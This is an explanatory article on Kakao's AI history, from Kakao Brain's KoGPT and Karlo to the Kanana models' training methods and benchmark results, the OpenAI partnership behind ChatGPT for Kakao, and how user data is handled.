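# Kakao's AI: Kakao Brain, the Kanana models, the OpenAI partnership and safety governance

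## Kakao Brain, KoGPT, Karlo and the 2024 reorganisation

Kakao is a South Korean internet company that runs KakaoTalk, the country's dominant messaging app, launched in March 2010. In the third quarter of 2026 KakaoTalk had 49.7 million monthly users in South Korea, a country of about 52 million people, according to company results reported by 정 (2026), in *카카오, 3분기 매출 2조867억·영업익 2403억원⋯카톡 광고·커머스 성장 [종합]*. The group also has businesses in payments, banking, taxi-hailing, music and web comics. Its revenue for the quarter was 2.09 trillion won, including 633 billion from advertising, subscriptions and shopping in KakaoTalk. Kakao is still losing money on AI services, about 64 billion won in the quarter.

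The company's registered head office is in Jeju City, on Jeju Island, but much of its AI work takes place in Pangyo, a technology district of Seongnam, south of Seoul. Its AI Campus is in Yongin, the city next to Seongnam.

A language model is a program that writes text by calculating which token is likely to come next, adding one and repeating. A token is a piece of text, often only part of a word. The model stores what it has learned in its parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training adjusts to improve the predictions. Developers count parameters in billions (B) as a rough measure of a model's size. After this general training, they can fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples to suit it to a particular job. A model has open weights if its developer publishes them so that other people can download the model and run it under a licence.

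Kakao founded Kakao Brain, its AI research subsidiary, in 2017. By March 2023 the subsidiary's chief executive, Kim Il-doo, was presenting it as an "ultra-large generative AI company", as The Asia Business Daily reported in *Kakao Brain "Focusing on Image Generation AI Models and AI Healthcare"*. It had teams for language models, image generation, medical imaging and drug discovery. Its two best-known products were KoGPT, which wrote Korean text, and Karlo, which made pictures. Kakao has since moved on from both to the Kanana models.

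### KoGPT

Kim announced KoGPT, a Korean counterpart to OpenAI's GPT-3, at Kakao's developer conference on 16 November 2021. Kakao Brain had trained it on 200 billion tokens of Korean text, according to Kang (2021) in *Kakao Brain Unveils Korean Super Large AI Language Model 'KoGPT'*. Its model card lists 6,166,502,400 parameters (Kakao Brain, *KakaoBrain project KoGPT*). KoGPT could take in 2,048 tokens at a time, a few pages of text at most, and a compressed version ran on a single graphics card with 16 GB of memory.

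That was small for the time. In the same year the internet company Naver unveiled HyperCLOVA, with 204B parameters, and LG unveiled EXAONE, with 300B, according to *초거대 AI 트렌드 및 이슈 분석*, a trend analysis from the South Korean research institute ETRI. Kim told the conference that Kakao Brain planned to increase the size and performance of its technology a hundredfold.

By Kakao Brain's own figures, KoGPT did well for its size. Kakao Brain tested it "few-shot", with a handful of worked examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning. KoGPT classified film reviews as positive or negative with 87.8% accuracy, against 88.2% for an 82B version of HyperCLOVA. It had an F1 score of 78.0 at sorting news headlines by topic, against HyperCLOVA's 72.7. F1 combines the share of items placed in a class that belong there with the share of the class's items that were found, and Kakao Brain reported it on a scale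 of 0 to 100. KoGPT was slightly behind at judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, with 64.3 against 65.1.

These numbers should be treated with some caution because Kakao Brain took the HyperCLOVA results from Naver's own paper rather than testing both models under the same conditions. The model card also once included a table of performance after fine-tuning. Kakao Brain deleted it after a complaint, conceding that it had compared different methods and could not confirm how the performance had been measured.

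Anyone could reuse KoGPT's program code under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The model's weights were also open, but their licence, CC BY-NC-ND 4.0, ruled out commercial use and sharing modified versions. A university could therefore fine-tune KoGPT for its own research but could not share the result, and a start-up could not build a product on the downloaded model. These limits fit poorly with Kim's stated aim of opening the technology to "general universities and startups". On 12 October 2022, Kakao (2022) gave developers another way to use KoGPT in a service by opening an API, which let their software send text to the model and receive its reply. Kakao Brain also worked with the art group Slitscope to make Sia, a version of KoGPT that learned from more than 13,000 poems and then produced a book of 53, as Lee reported in *Kakao Brain Publishes Poetry Collection Using Ultra-Large AI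 Language Model 'KoGPT'*.

Kakao Brain was open about KoGPT's safety risks but did little to reduce them. The English text of the model card says the training data, called the "ryan dataset", is known to contain profanity, lewd and politically charged content, and other harsh language. The Korean text adds that Kakao Brain had not processed the data to address this. KoGPT could therefore produce "socially unacceptable texts", and the developers said it was hard to predict which prompts would lead to them. They also drafted a request for users to email them any such output with its prompt, but the request is in a hidden comment in the file, so it doesn't appear on the page.

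### Karlo

Karlo followed in 2022. Kakao Brain's *Karlo-v1.0.alpha on COYO-100M and CC15M*, the model's public repository, describes Karlo as based on unCLIP, a design OpenAI had published that April, and the components it describes match that design.

unCLIP starts from an earlier OpenAI model, CLIP, which consists of two encoders. One turns a text into a list of numbers, an embedding, and the other does the same for an image. OpenAI trained them on captioned pictures so that a picture and its caption end up with similar embeddings. Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, worked out how to run the image half backwards, from embedding to picture. If y is the caption, z the image embedding and x the picture, their method is

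P(x | y) = P(x | z, y) · P(z | y)

In words: first draw a plausible image embedding for the caption, then draw a picture that fits both. Karlo does it like this:

1. CLIP's text encoder turns the prompt into a text embedding.
2. A network of 1B parameters, the prior, produces an image embedding to match. It works by diffusion, which means that it starts from random numbers and removes the noise bit by bit, here in 25 steps, with the prompt steering each step.
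3. The decoder, with 900 million parameters, also starts from noise and arrives at a picture of only 64 by 64 pixels. It takes 50 steps, or 25 in a fast mode, and both the image embedding and the prompt steer it.
4. Two further networks of 700 million parameters each enlarge the picture to 256 by 256 pixels in seven steps. One does the first six. Kakao Brain trained the other with a different objective, to restore fine detail, and it does the last.

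Ramesh and colleagues tested whether the prior helps, since the decoder could work from the text embedding directly. They scored the pictures by FID, a measure of how much a set of generated images differs statistically from real ones, where lower is better. The full system with a prior scored best, at 7.99. A decoder trained on text embeddings from the start scored 9.16, and a decoder trained on image embeddings but given text embeddings scored 16.55. Human judges also found the full system's pictures more photorealistic than those of the text-trained decoder, though only 57% of the time.

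Kakao Brain's changes were mostly about speed. It replaced a trainable text component in the decoder with CLIP's ready-made text encoder, and the seven-step enlargement was its own improvement. It left out OpenAI's final stage, which enlarges the picture to 1,024 by 1,024. On MS-COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, Kakao Brain measured an FID of 14.43 with 50 decoder steps and 15.24 with 25, so halving the steps made the score only slightly worse. OpenAI's figures above come from a different test, so comparing them with these doesn't show which system was better. Kakao Brain wrote that it had trained all components from scratch, but this cannot include CLIP, OpenAI's model for linking words and pictures, which Kakao Brain took from OpenAI's public repository.

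The training data consisted of 115 million image-text pairs. About 15 million came from two existing collections, CC3M and CC12M. The other 100 million were selected from Kakao Brain's own COYO-700M, and the company describes this selection only as high-quality.

Byeon, Park, Kim and colleagues (2022) write in *Dataset Card for COYO-700M* that they built the dataset from about 10 billion images in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, each paired with its alt-text, the short description that a web page can attach to an image. Automatic filters removed a pair if the image was very small, if the text was not in English, had fewer than three words or contained a word from lists of obscenities, or if either of two detectors of sexual content scored the image above 0.5. That left 747 million pairs, roughly one in thirteen, which nobody checked by hand. The dataset provides the images' web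 addresses and the texts under a permissive licence, but the images remain under their owners' terms.

Kakao Brain warned that the dataset might still contain disturbing material, recommended it for research only, and advised against using it for commercial products without further cleaning. The card's sections on social impact, biases and other limitations each contain only the same sentence, saying that a paper would be released soon.

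Karlo's licence was looser than KoGPT's and allowed commercial use. Kakao Brain "highly recommended" that users add a safety checker to screen the generated images, and disclaimed responsibility for what anyone did with them. As with KoGPT, the developers described the hazard and left the filtering to whoever ran the model.

### Why KoGPT 2.0 never appeared

In March 2023 Kakao Brain's chief technology officer, Kim Kwang-seop, promised a new large language model within the first half of the year. The release was delayed to October 2023, and then again. In April 2024 Kakao's new chief executive, Chung Shina, told reporters that it was hard to say when the model would come out. Chung said Kakao would concentrate on services because so many models were already available, Maeil Business Newspaper reported in *Kakao to merge with Kakao Brain to boost AI business*. An unnamed industry insider told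 the paper that the leadership doubted releasing its own model would bring much benefit, and preferred to improve KakaoTalk and find AI services that earned money. Jeong (2024) reported in *Kakao to launch AI messenger service Kanana in H1 2025* that Kakao had shelved KoGPT 2.0 for good by October.

This commercial explanation may well be true, though it leaves open whether KoGPT 2.0 was any good. A company has less reason to withhold a clearly superior model, but Kakao published no results by which to judge this one.

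Jeong wrote in the press that the original KoGPT had "failed to impress the market" and that Kakao had lagged behind rivals at home and abroad for years. Kakao's shares fell 5.2% on the day it presented its next AI service in October 2024. Chung, the chief executive, partly conceded the criticism in November 2026, telling investors that AI services had spread more slowly that year than the capital market expected and calling this a painful verdict to accept, as 정 (2026) reported in *카카오 "더 속도감 있게 AI 서비스 확대⋯매출 10% 이상 성장 달성 가능"*.

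### The 2024 reorganisation

Kakao also reorganised as it turned towards services. Kakao Brain transferred part of its business to Kakao and, months later, merged with a company other than Kakao. People often describe these changes as a merger between Kakao and Kakao Brain, and Jeong dates such a merger to May 2024.

Maeil Business Newspaper reported in April that Kakao Brain's staff had heard the plan at an internal town hall meeting. By then Kakao had hired Lee Sang-ho, a former chief technology officer of SK Telecom, as chief AI officer to lead a new AI organisation at the parent company. On 2 May Kakao's board approved the transfer of Kakao Brain's language model and image generation business to Kakao. Chung's reason was that AI had passed the stage of proving the technology and now had to be of practical use, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao and Kakao Brain Merge Organizations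 to Accelerate AI Development*. Kakao Brain continued to exist as a legal entity. It kept only its medical imaging organisation, according to Maeil Business Newspaper's *Kakao to absorb AI subsidiary Kakao Brain*.

The transfer was completed in June. By 11 June Kakao had moved its AI staff into a new unit named Kanana, a name it later also gave to its models and some of its services. According to *Kakao Establishes AI Dedicated Team 'Kanana'* in The Asia Business Daily, the unit was split into Kanana Alpha, which developed models under Kim Byung-hak, until then co-chief executive of Kakao Brain, and Kanana X, which developed services under Lee Sang-ho. Both men gave up their previous posts to lead these teams, although by October the press was again calling Lee chief AI officer.

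That left Kakao Brain with little besides a medical imaging team. On 23 August Kakao announced that what remained would merge on 1 October with DK Techin, a subsidiary that built and maintained IT systems, as Lee (2024) reported in *Kakao to merge dk techin and Kakao Brain*. Kakao was reducing its number of subsidiaries, which had already fallen from 138 to 123 that year. Kakao Brain planned to spin off the imaging team before the merger as a new company, CXR Lab. The team, under Bae Ung in 2023, had been working on software to draft reports on chest X-rays, usually abbreviated as CXR.

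DK Techin merged into Kakao Brain, according to Lee, which would make Kakao Brain the legal survivor, but DK Techin's name lasted. In August 2026 Kakao's board approved a plan to split the group in early 2027, if shareholders agree, into Kakao AI, with KakaoTalk and the AI business, and Kakao X, with finance, content and mobility. DK Techin is among the subsidiaries due to go to Kakao AI, according to 정 (2026), in *카카오, 카카오AI와 카카오X로 인적 분할⋯김범수 "AI 시대 성장 구조 재설계" [상보]*. Most likely, Kakao Brain absorbed DK Techin and then took its name. If so, the company that Kakao founded in 2017 for AI research still exists as an IT services firm.

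## How the Kanana models are built and how they perform

Kakao gave up on KoGPT 2.0 but kept developing its own language models, since 2024 under the name Kanana. The technical report *Kanana* (Bak, Jung, Kim et al., February 2025) describes how the first three were built. Kanana Flag has 32.5B parameters, Kanana Essence 9.8B and Kanana Nano 2.1B, and all three work in Korean and English.

The team wanted good results from little computation, and most of its methods reduce the computation needed. It copied the architecture of Llama 3, Meta's open-weight model, and used Llama 3's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. It did not use Llama 3's weights or outputs to train Kanana.

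### Pre-training

The team collected English and Korean web pages, academic papers, encyclopedias, code, and instruction data (requests paired with good answers), all from public sources and none from Kakao's services. Some texts in public collections were damaged, so the team extracted them again. In an open copy of Korean Wikipedia, for instance, the article on the Coriolis effect had lost its formulas. Software then removed duplicate and low-quality web pages and anonymised personal details.

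Next, a classifier picked out the best of the remaining pages. A good one already existed for English, but the team had to train its own to recognise educational text in Korean. The first version rated almost everything as uneducational, so the team retrained it several times, each time adding the educational pages that the previous version had found. After filtering, the training set contained 3 trillion tokens.

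To test the Korean filter, the team trained Llama 3 8B further on 25 billion tokens, half English and half Korean. The model's score on KMMLU, a Korean multiple-choice exam in many subjects, rose from 40.3 to 42.0 with Kakao's unfiltered Korean pages and to 44.2 with the filtered ones. Better English text also raised the Korean scores, by only 0.5 to 1.3 points but with all three of the Korean collections they tried. Bak and colleagues take this as a sign that knowledge carries over between the languages.

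Training from scratch then ran in two stages. An 8B and a 26.8B model learned first from 2.7 trillion tokens of mixed quality, then from 300 billion tokens of the best material. In the second stage, the 8B model's average over six benchmarks rose from 46.8 to 57.4, and the 26.8B model's from 58.3 to 67.0. Most of the gain was in code and maths. The 8B model rose from 35.0 to 57.1 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but only from 63.5 to 64.2 on MMLU, the English counterpart of KMMLU. The team did not train a comparison model on ordinary text for those last 300 billion tokens, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the quality of the data.

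The team next used depth up-scaling, which adds layers to a trained model and then continues the training, so that the larger model keeps most of what the smaller one learned. The layers are stacked, and each revises the numbers that represent the text and passes them on. The team enlarged the 26.8B model to 32.5B and the 8B model to 9.8B, and trained each on another 200 billion tokens, half from each stage's mixture. The averages rose to 69.2 and 60.1. Here too, the extra text may explain part of the improvement.

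### What up-scaling saves

Training a model takes about 6 × parameters × tokens arithmetic operations. Let N₀ be the original size and D₀ the tokens it learned from, and N₁ and D₁ the same for the enlarged model. For Kanana Flag:

6(N₀D₀ + N₁D₁) = 6(26.8×10⁹ × 3×10¹² + 32.5×10⁹ × 0.2×10¹²) ≈ 5.2×10²³

If the model had been at full size throughout, the cost would have been:

6N₁(D₀ + D₁) = 6 × 32.5×10⁹ × 3.2×10¹² ≈ 6.2×10²³

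Up-scaling therefore saved about 16%, because the first 3 trillion tokens passed through a smaller model. Bak and colleagues report a saving of 11.06% for the two enlarged models together. The calculation gives exactly that figure if both models would otherwise have been trained from scratch on 3 trillion tokens instead of 3.2 trillion.

Kakao advertised a much larger reduction in training costs, of over 50% compared with similarly sized models. Up-scaling can't explain a reduction that large. Kakao probably achieved it by training on far less text than its rivals. Kanana Flag was trained on 3.2 trillion tokens, compared with 6.5 trillion for LG's EXAONE 3.5 32B, 13 trillion for Google's Gemma 2 27B and 18 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B. By the same formula, Flag took about 58% less computation than EXAONE, 75% less than Gemma and 85% less than Qwen. So the claim holds, at least for computation.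 But any developer can save money by training on less text, so the saving has to be weighed against any loss in performance.

### Shrinking a model

To make Kanana Nano, the team instead shrank the 8B model, starting with pruning. It ran a small sample of text through the model, measured how strongly each part responded, and removed the least important parts. Attention heads, the parts that relate each word to earlier ones, work in groups, and the team removed the same number from each group. When it skipped this precaution in a trial with a 1.3B model, the average score fell from 36.4 to 20.1.

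Pruning lowers a model's performance, so the team used distillation to restore it. In distillation, the small model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a larger one, here the 8B model, gives to every possible next token, instead of learning which token came next, as in ordinary training. The team went from 8B to 4.5B and then to 2.1B parameters, using 300 billion tokens each time, because pruning too much at once reduced performance too much.

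Kanana Nano averaged 50.1 on the six benchmarks. The team also trained a model of the same design from scratch on ten times as much text, and it averaged only 43.1.

The saving in computation was less than tenfold, though. Bak and colleagues count only the computation used to train the small model, not that used to run the 8B model over the text to get its probabilities. Running a model takes roughly 2 operations per parameter per token. With that and the 4.5B step included, training Nano took around 2.1×10²² operations, compared with 3.8×10²² from scratch. This is still a saving of over 40%, and the resulting model was better.

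The method has limits. The team kept shrinking the model down to 192 million parameters, and this smallest version scored 26.1 on MMLU, where guessing would score about 25.

### Post-training

At this point the models could continue a text but were not good at answering requests. The team fine-tuned them on 1.2 million examples: 492,000 on code, 260,000 on maths, 230,000 on following instructions, 120,000 on general chat and 96,000 on safety. Each kind of data mostly improved the skill it covered. Without the maths examples, maths scores fell by about 40% and other scores hardly changed.

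The next stage was preference optimisation, which uses pairs of responses to the same request and trains the model to make the better response more likely relative to the worse one. The change is measured against a fixed copy of the model, which discourages the model from moving too far from that copy.

The team did a first round with existing pairs and a second with responses that the model wrote during training. For the second round it needed a reward model, which gives each response a score r. The team trained it on the assumption that the chance of people preferring response A to response B is

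P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of 2 means 88%. These scores turned the model's own responses into new training pairs.

In one example of this effect, the team asked the model to put four dates into the form YYYY/MM/DD. The model wrote a Python program to do it after fine-tuning, and another after the first round of preference optimisation. After the second round, it gave the four dates directly.

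### Scores in early 2025

Bak and colleagues compared the finished Kanana Flag with models of similar size. The Korean benchmarks in the table are KMMLU, HAE-RAE (knowledge specific to Korea) and KoMT-Bench (conversation, judged by GPT-4o). The English ones are MMLU, HumanEval+ (programming) and MATH (harder maths problems). KoMT-Bench scores are out of 10 and the rest are out of 100.

| Model | KMMLU | HAE-RAE | KoMT-Bench | MMLU | HumanEval+ | MATH |
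|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kanana Flag 32.5B | 64.2 | 68.2 | 8.06 | 81.1 | 77.4 | 57.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 59.4 | 48.3 | 7.85 | 84.4 | 82.3 | 81.9 |
| EXAONE 3.5 32B | 55.4 | 52.3 | 7.91 | 78.3 | 78.7 | 76.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 50.0 | 46.0 | 7.37 | 78.0 | 70.1 | 53.8 |

Flag was the best of these in Korean and competitive in English, but it scored 24 points below Qwen on MATH. Its weakness in maths may be partly due to training on less text.

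Flag's lead on KMMLU also depends on how the test is run. The table shows results when the models reasoned step by step, without worked examples. When the team gave them five worked examples and had them answer directly, Flag's lead over Qwen shrank from 4.8 points to 0.9. The lead on HAE-RAE is more robust, since Flag was well ahead under both methods.

The testing method matters even more for small models. With step-by-step reasoning, Kanana Nano scored 38.5 on KMMLU, while LG's EXAONE 3.5 2.4B scored only 14.3. Random guessing would score about 25, so the LG model was probably failing to give its answers in the required form. With worked examples, the LG model scored 43.6, slightly above Nano's 42.9.

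In Bak and colleagues' own results, Flag scores 77.7 on MMLU and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B scores 78.9, yet they write that Flag outperforms it on both MMLU and KMMLU.

The team also adapted the models to specific tasks, including answering questions from supplied documents, where a model can make things up. Further training raised Kanana Essence's score for faithfulness to the documents from 32.6 to 65.3, but lowered its helpfulness score from 55.9 to 52.7. The team then merged the new model with the old one, and the merged model scored 57.4 for faithfulness and 57.3 for helpfulness. These scores come from Kakao's own Korean test, which has only 115 examples.

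### Kanana-1.5 and Kanana-2

Of its first-generation models, Kakao released only the 2.1B models' weights, "to promote research on Korean language models". It was more permissive with Kanana-1.5, which it described as open source for commercial use and specialized in complex tasks.

Kanana-2 followed on 19 December 2025, with a new design. According to Kakao (2025), it is a mixture of experts, which uses only the necessary part of its parameters for each token. Many layers in such a model contain a set of smaller networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. This makes the model cheaper and faster to run, although all its parameters still have to fit in memory.

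Kanana-2 also uses multi-head latent attention, which compresses the numbers a language model stores for every earlier token and uses to generate the next one. Without compression, this store becomes very large in long conversations. Kakao also extended the models from Korean and English to Japanese, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese.

Kakao built Kanana-2 mainly to power AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. To do this, a model needs tool calling, the ability to request an action from another program, such as a calendar or a search engine, and continue with the result. In Kakao's earlier work on tool calling, a specially trained 8B Kanana model got 88% of single tool requests right on the company's own Korean test, compared with 93% for GPT-4o.

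Kakao reported that Kanana-2 was more than three times as good as Kanana-1.5-32.5B at tool calling over several turns of conversation. The announcement gave no scores, so the gain could be from a very low base. Kakao also said Kanana-2 was on par with Qwen3-30B-A3B, an Alibaba model of similar design whose name indicates 30B parameters with about 3B active at a time.

Kakao released the weights of three versions: a base model, an instruction-following model and its first open reasoning model. It later added four upgraded versions.

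### The small models of 2026

In July 2026 Kakao opened the weights of 3B and 1.3B models, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. According to the model card, Kakao's *kanana-2-3b-base* (2026), Kakao followed a familiar method, training the 3B model from scratch and then pruning and distilling it in steps to 2B, 1.3B and 0.9B. It did not release the 0.9B model. The models' new tokenizer handles Korean over 30% more efficiently than the previous generation's, so the same sentence takes fewer tokens and less computation to process.

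Kakao designed the 1.3B model to run on phones, where memory is scarce. In three out of four layers it looks back only at the last 1,024 tokens, and in the fourth at everything. For a text of 32,768 tokens, the store of earlier tokens shrinks to

1/4 + 3/4 × 1,024/32,768 ≈ 27.3%

of its full size, which matches Kakao's figure of a 72.7% saving.

*카카오, '카나나' 경량 언어모델 4종 오픈소스 공개…스마트폰서 구동 가능* (박, 2026) reported Kakao's claim that the models beat the latest open models of similar size on most leading benchmarks, including maths. Kakao's own tables don't support the maths claim. The 3B instruction model scored lower than the smaller Qwen3-1.7B on all three maths tests, including MATH-500 (61.2 against 72.0), and also on MMLU.

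The Korean results are much better. On KoSimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge in Korean, the 1.3B model scored 17.8 and Qwen3-1.7B scored 2.8. The 1.3B model also beat both Qwen models at Korean conversation and on two of the three instruction-following tests, but lost to both on the third. All four models did poorly at tool calling over several turns, with the 3B model scoring 17.1 out of 100 and the other three between 4 and 7.

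### Embedding, decision and speech models

Kakao has since built more specialised models on these, including two embedding models released on 29 October 2026. They produce embeddings, as Karlo's text encoder did, so that a program can find texts with similar meanings. The models have 3B and 1.3B parameters, and Kakao trained the smaller one by distillation. In Kakao's tests, they beat Qwen3-Embedding-4B and a Nemotron model in Korean and performed about as well as them in English, according to 박 (2026), in *카카오, '카나나' 임베딩 모델 공개…개인화 AI 에이전트 개발 활용 가능*.

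The decision model Kanana-2-v-decide followed on 6 November. It takes text and images and returns probabilities, a choice from a list or a score, but no sentences. If a customer sends a shop a photo of a broken product, for example, the model can estimate the probability of damage and sort the request, and the shop's software can then act on the result. The model converts the question and the options into lists of numbers and compares them. It can store the numbers for common options, which saves computation.

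Kakao measured an average response time of under 0.04 seconds on one H200 graphics processor and said the model was about 43 times as fast as GPT-6 Luna. But 전 (2026) pointed out in *카카오, 문장 대신 확률·점수 내놓는 AI 공개...에이전트 판단 지원* that Kakao did not disclose how it ran GPT-6 Luna or how long the inputs were. A small model that writes no text should be much faster than a general one anyway. Kakao also reported that its model was the most accurate of those it compared, which included decision models from Microsoft, Perplexity and the Korean company Upstage. It used two tests, a public one and its own set of 15,909 questions in Korean.

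Kanana-o is Kakao's multimodal model, which handles text, images and speech. Users can tell it how to speak, for instance sadly, like a sports commentator or in the dialect of Gyeongsang, a region in the south-east. 정 (2026) reported in *"경상도 사투리로 읽어줘"⋯카카오, AI '카나나-오' 음성 생성 기술 고도화* that Kakao gave Kanana-o 94.5 on a Korean test of how well speech follows such instructions, against 91.1 for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini-tts and 95.4 for a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both of the other models were from older generations by then.

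By October Kakao had developed an on-device version of Kanana-o. It planned to release the audio-processing part by the end of the year, after the image-processing part, according to 변 (2026) in *카카오, 온디바이스용 '카나나-o' 모델 확보…멀티모달 AI 기술 순차 공개*. Kakao is also working on AI that can respond aloud while the user is still talking, and on live interpreting, as 안 (2026) reported in *"말하는 중에도 맞장구 척척"…카카오, 사람처럼 대화하는 AI 개발*.

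The small language models, the embedding models and the decision model are all covered by Kakao's own Kanana licence, which permits commercial use. In July 박 described it as free of separate restrictions, but according to the October report on the embedding models, commercial use is subject to the licence's conditions.

### The 155B model and Kanana's rivals

On 6 September 2026, 이데일리's *[단독] 카카오, 1550억개 ‘카나나’ 승부수…“외부 AI 의존 벗고 서빙비 낮춘다* (2026) reported that Kakao had practically finished training a 155B Kanana model, its largest and over five times the size of the 30B one. Kakao does not appear to have released it or published any scores for it since.

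Even this model would be much smaller than the largest Korean one. In July LG released the weights of K-EXAONE 2.0, which has 750B parameters, according to 이 (2026), in *[AI는 지금] LG, 더 크게 진화한 'K-엑사원'…확산 속도전*. LG expanded the weights of an earlier model instead of starting from scratch, much as Kakao did on a smaller scale with Kanana Flag. Size is only a rough guide to quality, and there are no scores for the 155B model to show how close the two are.

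It is also hard to tell how Kanana ranks globally, because the evidence comes from Kakao's own tests. For general abilities, these mostly compare Kanana with open models of similar size, especially Qwen. They are good evidence that Kanana is strong in Korean for its size, and they show a weakness in maths that has lasted from 2025 into 2026. They don't measure the gap between Kanana and the strongest systems, but a model that was level with a 30B Qwen model in December 2025 is very probably far behind the best models of late 2026.

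Kakao wants to offer the "closest" AI rather than the "biggest", and to choose a model that suits the difficulty of each request, as 이 (2026) reported in *쉬운 일은 폰에서" 카카오 AI, GPU 덜 쓰는 '카나나' 전략*. The 155B model would replace outside AI for some of the harder requests, and 이데일리 presented it as a way for Kakao to rely less on other companies' models and spend less on running its services.

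## The OpenAI partnership and AI inside KakaoTalk

ChatGPT is the best-known outside AI in KakaoTalk, and Kakao offers it in partnership with its developer, OpenAI. Chung and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the partnership in Seoul on 4 February 2025, after talks that began in September 2024. It was OpenAI's first strategic partnership with a South Korean company.

### The agreement

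Kakao (2025) announced that it would use OpenAI's models in KakaoTalk and in the Kanana service, a separate app whose assistant could take part in private and group chats. The app was still in development at the time. The two companies would also develop products together, and Kakao planned to give its staff ChatGPT Enterprise.

For Kakao, the deal was part of "model orchestration", its strategy since October 2024 of combining its own models with outside ones. Kakao published its report on the first three Kanana models in the same month as the deal, so The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Announces Strategic Partnership with OpenAI* went too far in describing the strategy as choosing ready-made models instead of developing a language model.

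Altman said that OpenAI shared a long-term vision with Kakao and was very interested in combining AI and messaging. Competition from the Chinese developer DeepSeek was probably a more pressing motive. DeepSeek had just shaken the industry with a strong and apparently cheap model, and OpenAI was looking for allies, according to *OpenAI partners with one of South Korea's tech giants* (2025), an AFP report in Fortune. Kim Jang-hyun, a data scientist at Sungkyunkwan University, told AFP that OpenAI might use South Korea as "a testing ground before expanding globally".

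Chung would not discuss the joint products or the size of the investment. Kakao's announcement also gave no financial terms and did not mention what user data OpenAI would receive.

### ChatGPT for Kakao

The partnership's main result so far is ChatGPT for Kakao, which the companies previewed in September 2025 and launched on 28 October. Users open it with a button at the top of KakaoTalk's chat tab. They can post its answers in a chat room or use a shortcut to ask it a question during a conversation. The service is available only in South Korea. Limited use is free, and people can pay for more through ChatGPT Plus, OpenAI's ordinary subscription.

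People can link an existing ChatGPT account or sign up with their Kakao account. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Kakao* explains that signing up this way creates a ChatGPT account that also works in OpenAI's own app. Kakao is therefore signing up customers for OpenAI as well as for itself.

ChatGPT in KakaoTalk includes Kakao Tools, a feature missing from ordinary ChatGPT that connects it to Kakao's services. At launch these were maps, bookings, gifts and the music service Melon. If someone asks where to buy croffles (waffles made from croissant dough) near Hapjeong Station, for example, ChatGPT sends the relevant details to KakaoMap and shows the results in the chat. For a gift or a hotel room, ChatGPT suggests options and provides a link. Although Kakao (2025) calls Kakao Tools an AI agent, users of this version complete the purchase or booking themselves in Kakao's own service.

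### Sign-ups and active users

In February 2026 Chung told investors that ChatGPT for Kakao had gained 2 million users immediately after its launch and had since reached 8 million, according to The Asia Business Daily's *[Conference Call] Kakao*. The figure rose to 11 million in May and about 13 million in August. Kakao described the May and August figures as cumulative sign-ups, which include people who tried the service once and never returned. The February figure is probably cumulative too.

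Sign-ups have slowed, from 3 million between the February and May reports to 2 million between May and August, but the people who stayed seem to be using the service more. In May Chung said that monthly users had nearly doubled in a quarter and that each was sending more than twice as many messages, as reported in The Asia Business Daily's *[Conference Call] "ChatGPT for Kakao Surpasses 11 Million Subscribers* (2026). Chung did not give the number of monthly users. By August the average user was sending over six messages a day and spending close to eight minutes on the service, according to The Asia Business Daily's report on the August call.

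Kakao's target is 10 million monthly users by the end of 2026 across all the AI services in KakaoTalk, not only ChatGPT for Kakao. In November Chung still expected to reach it, and wanted more than 20 million daily users by 2030 (박, 2026, *정신아 "카카오 AI 전략, 답변→실행으로…12월 '카나나 스페이스' 시범 운영*). More use has not yet improved Kakao's finances. The AI services lost more in the third quarter than in the second, and outsourcing and infrastructure costs rose 8%, partly because of AI, as 정 reported.

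OpenAI's own ChatGPT app is considerably bigger, with 18.76 million monthly users in South Korea in October 2026, up 44% in a year, according to estimates by the analytics service Mobile Index cited in *한국인 1800만명 '챗GPT' 쓴다⋯사용시간은 2배↑* (최, 2026). That is nearly twice what Kakao hopes to reach with all its AI services, and it excludes people who use ChatGPT on the web. Users spent an average of 163 minutes on the app that month, or about five minutes a day. Kakao's figure of eight minutes is higher, but it could be an average over only the days on which people opened the service.

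### What happens to user data

CDO Magazine's *Popular South Korean Messenger KakaoTalk to Get ChatGPT Functionality* (2025) said the partnership would provide OpenAI with "valuable training and user behavior data", but gave no source. Whether the claim was right depends on the service, because the Kanana app and ChatGPT for Kakao have very different rules.

The claim appears to be wrong for the Kanana app. In December 2024 Kakao asked South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), for a preliminary adequacy assessment, in which a company consults the regulator about privacy risks before launching a service. The PIPC approved Kakao's plans in March 2025. The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao AI Chatbot 'Kanana' Data Not Stored or Trained by OpenAI* reported that OpenAI could neither store the app's conversations nor train on them. Kakao would keep the conversations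 on its own servers and use its own model to process sensitive details such as card numbers.

If OpenAI's models had to process a conversation containing personal information, Kakao would first encrypt that information. The article's subheading has "redacted" instead, which makes more sense, since a language model can do little with encrypted text. Kakao had to get separate consent before training its own models on users' conversations.

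Before launch, Kakao promised safeguards to keep its users' data out of ChatGPT's training and to make any exchange of data with OpenAI temporary, according to MLex's *South Korean PIPC approves Kakao's AI agent messenger service with privacy safeguards* (2025). The PIPC planned to check after launch whether Kakao was keeping these promises, but does not appear to have published a result. Kakao has since dropped the app, with 15 October 2026 as its last day, according to a ZDNet Korea headline.

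The magazine's claim fits ChatGPT for Kakao much better. Kakao says users can choose whether to save their conversations and whether to allow AI training on their data. But OpenAI's policies apply to "the copy of every conversation that is in ChatGPT", and OpenAI's *Korea privacy policy* (2026) lets the company train its models on what users write unless they opt out. In January 2026 the PIPC published instructions for opting out in ChatGPT and Google's Gemini.

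OpenAI also collects data on behaviour. Its *Korea Consent Form Information* lists the features people use, when they use them, their device and their general location. For people on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan, it also lists the ads they view or click on.

OpenAI can get training and behaviour data from ChatGPT for Kakao. The terms don't give it the ordinary messages people send each other on KakaoTalk, but someone who pastes a friend's message into ChatGPT shares it with OpenAI, whether or not the friend would have agreed.

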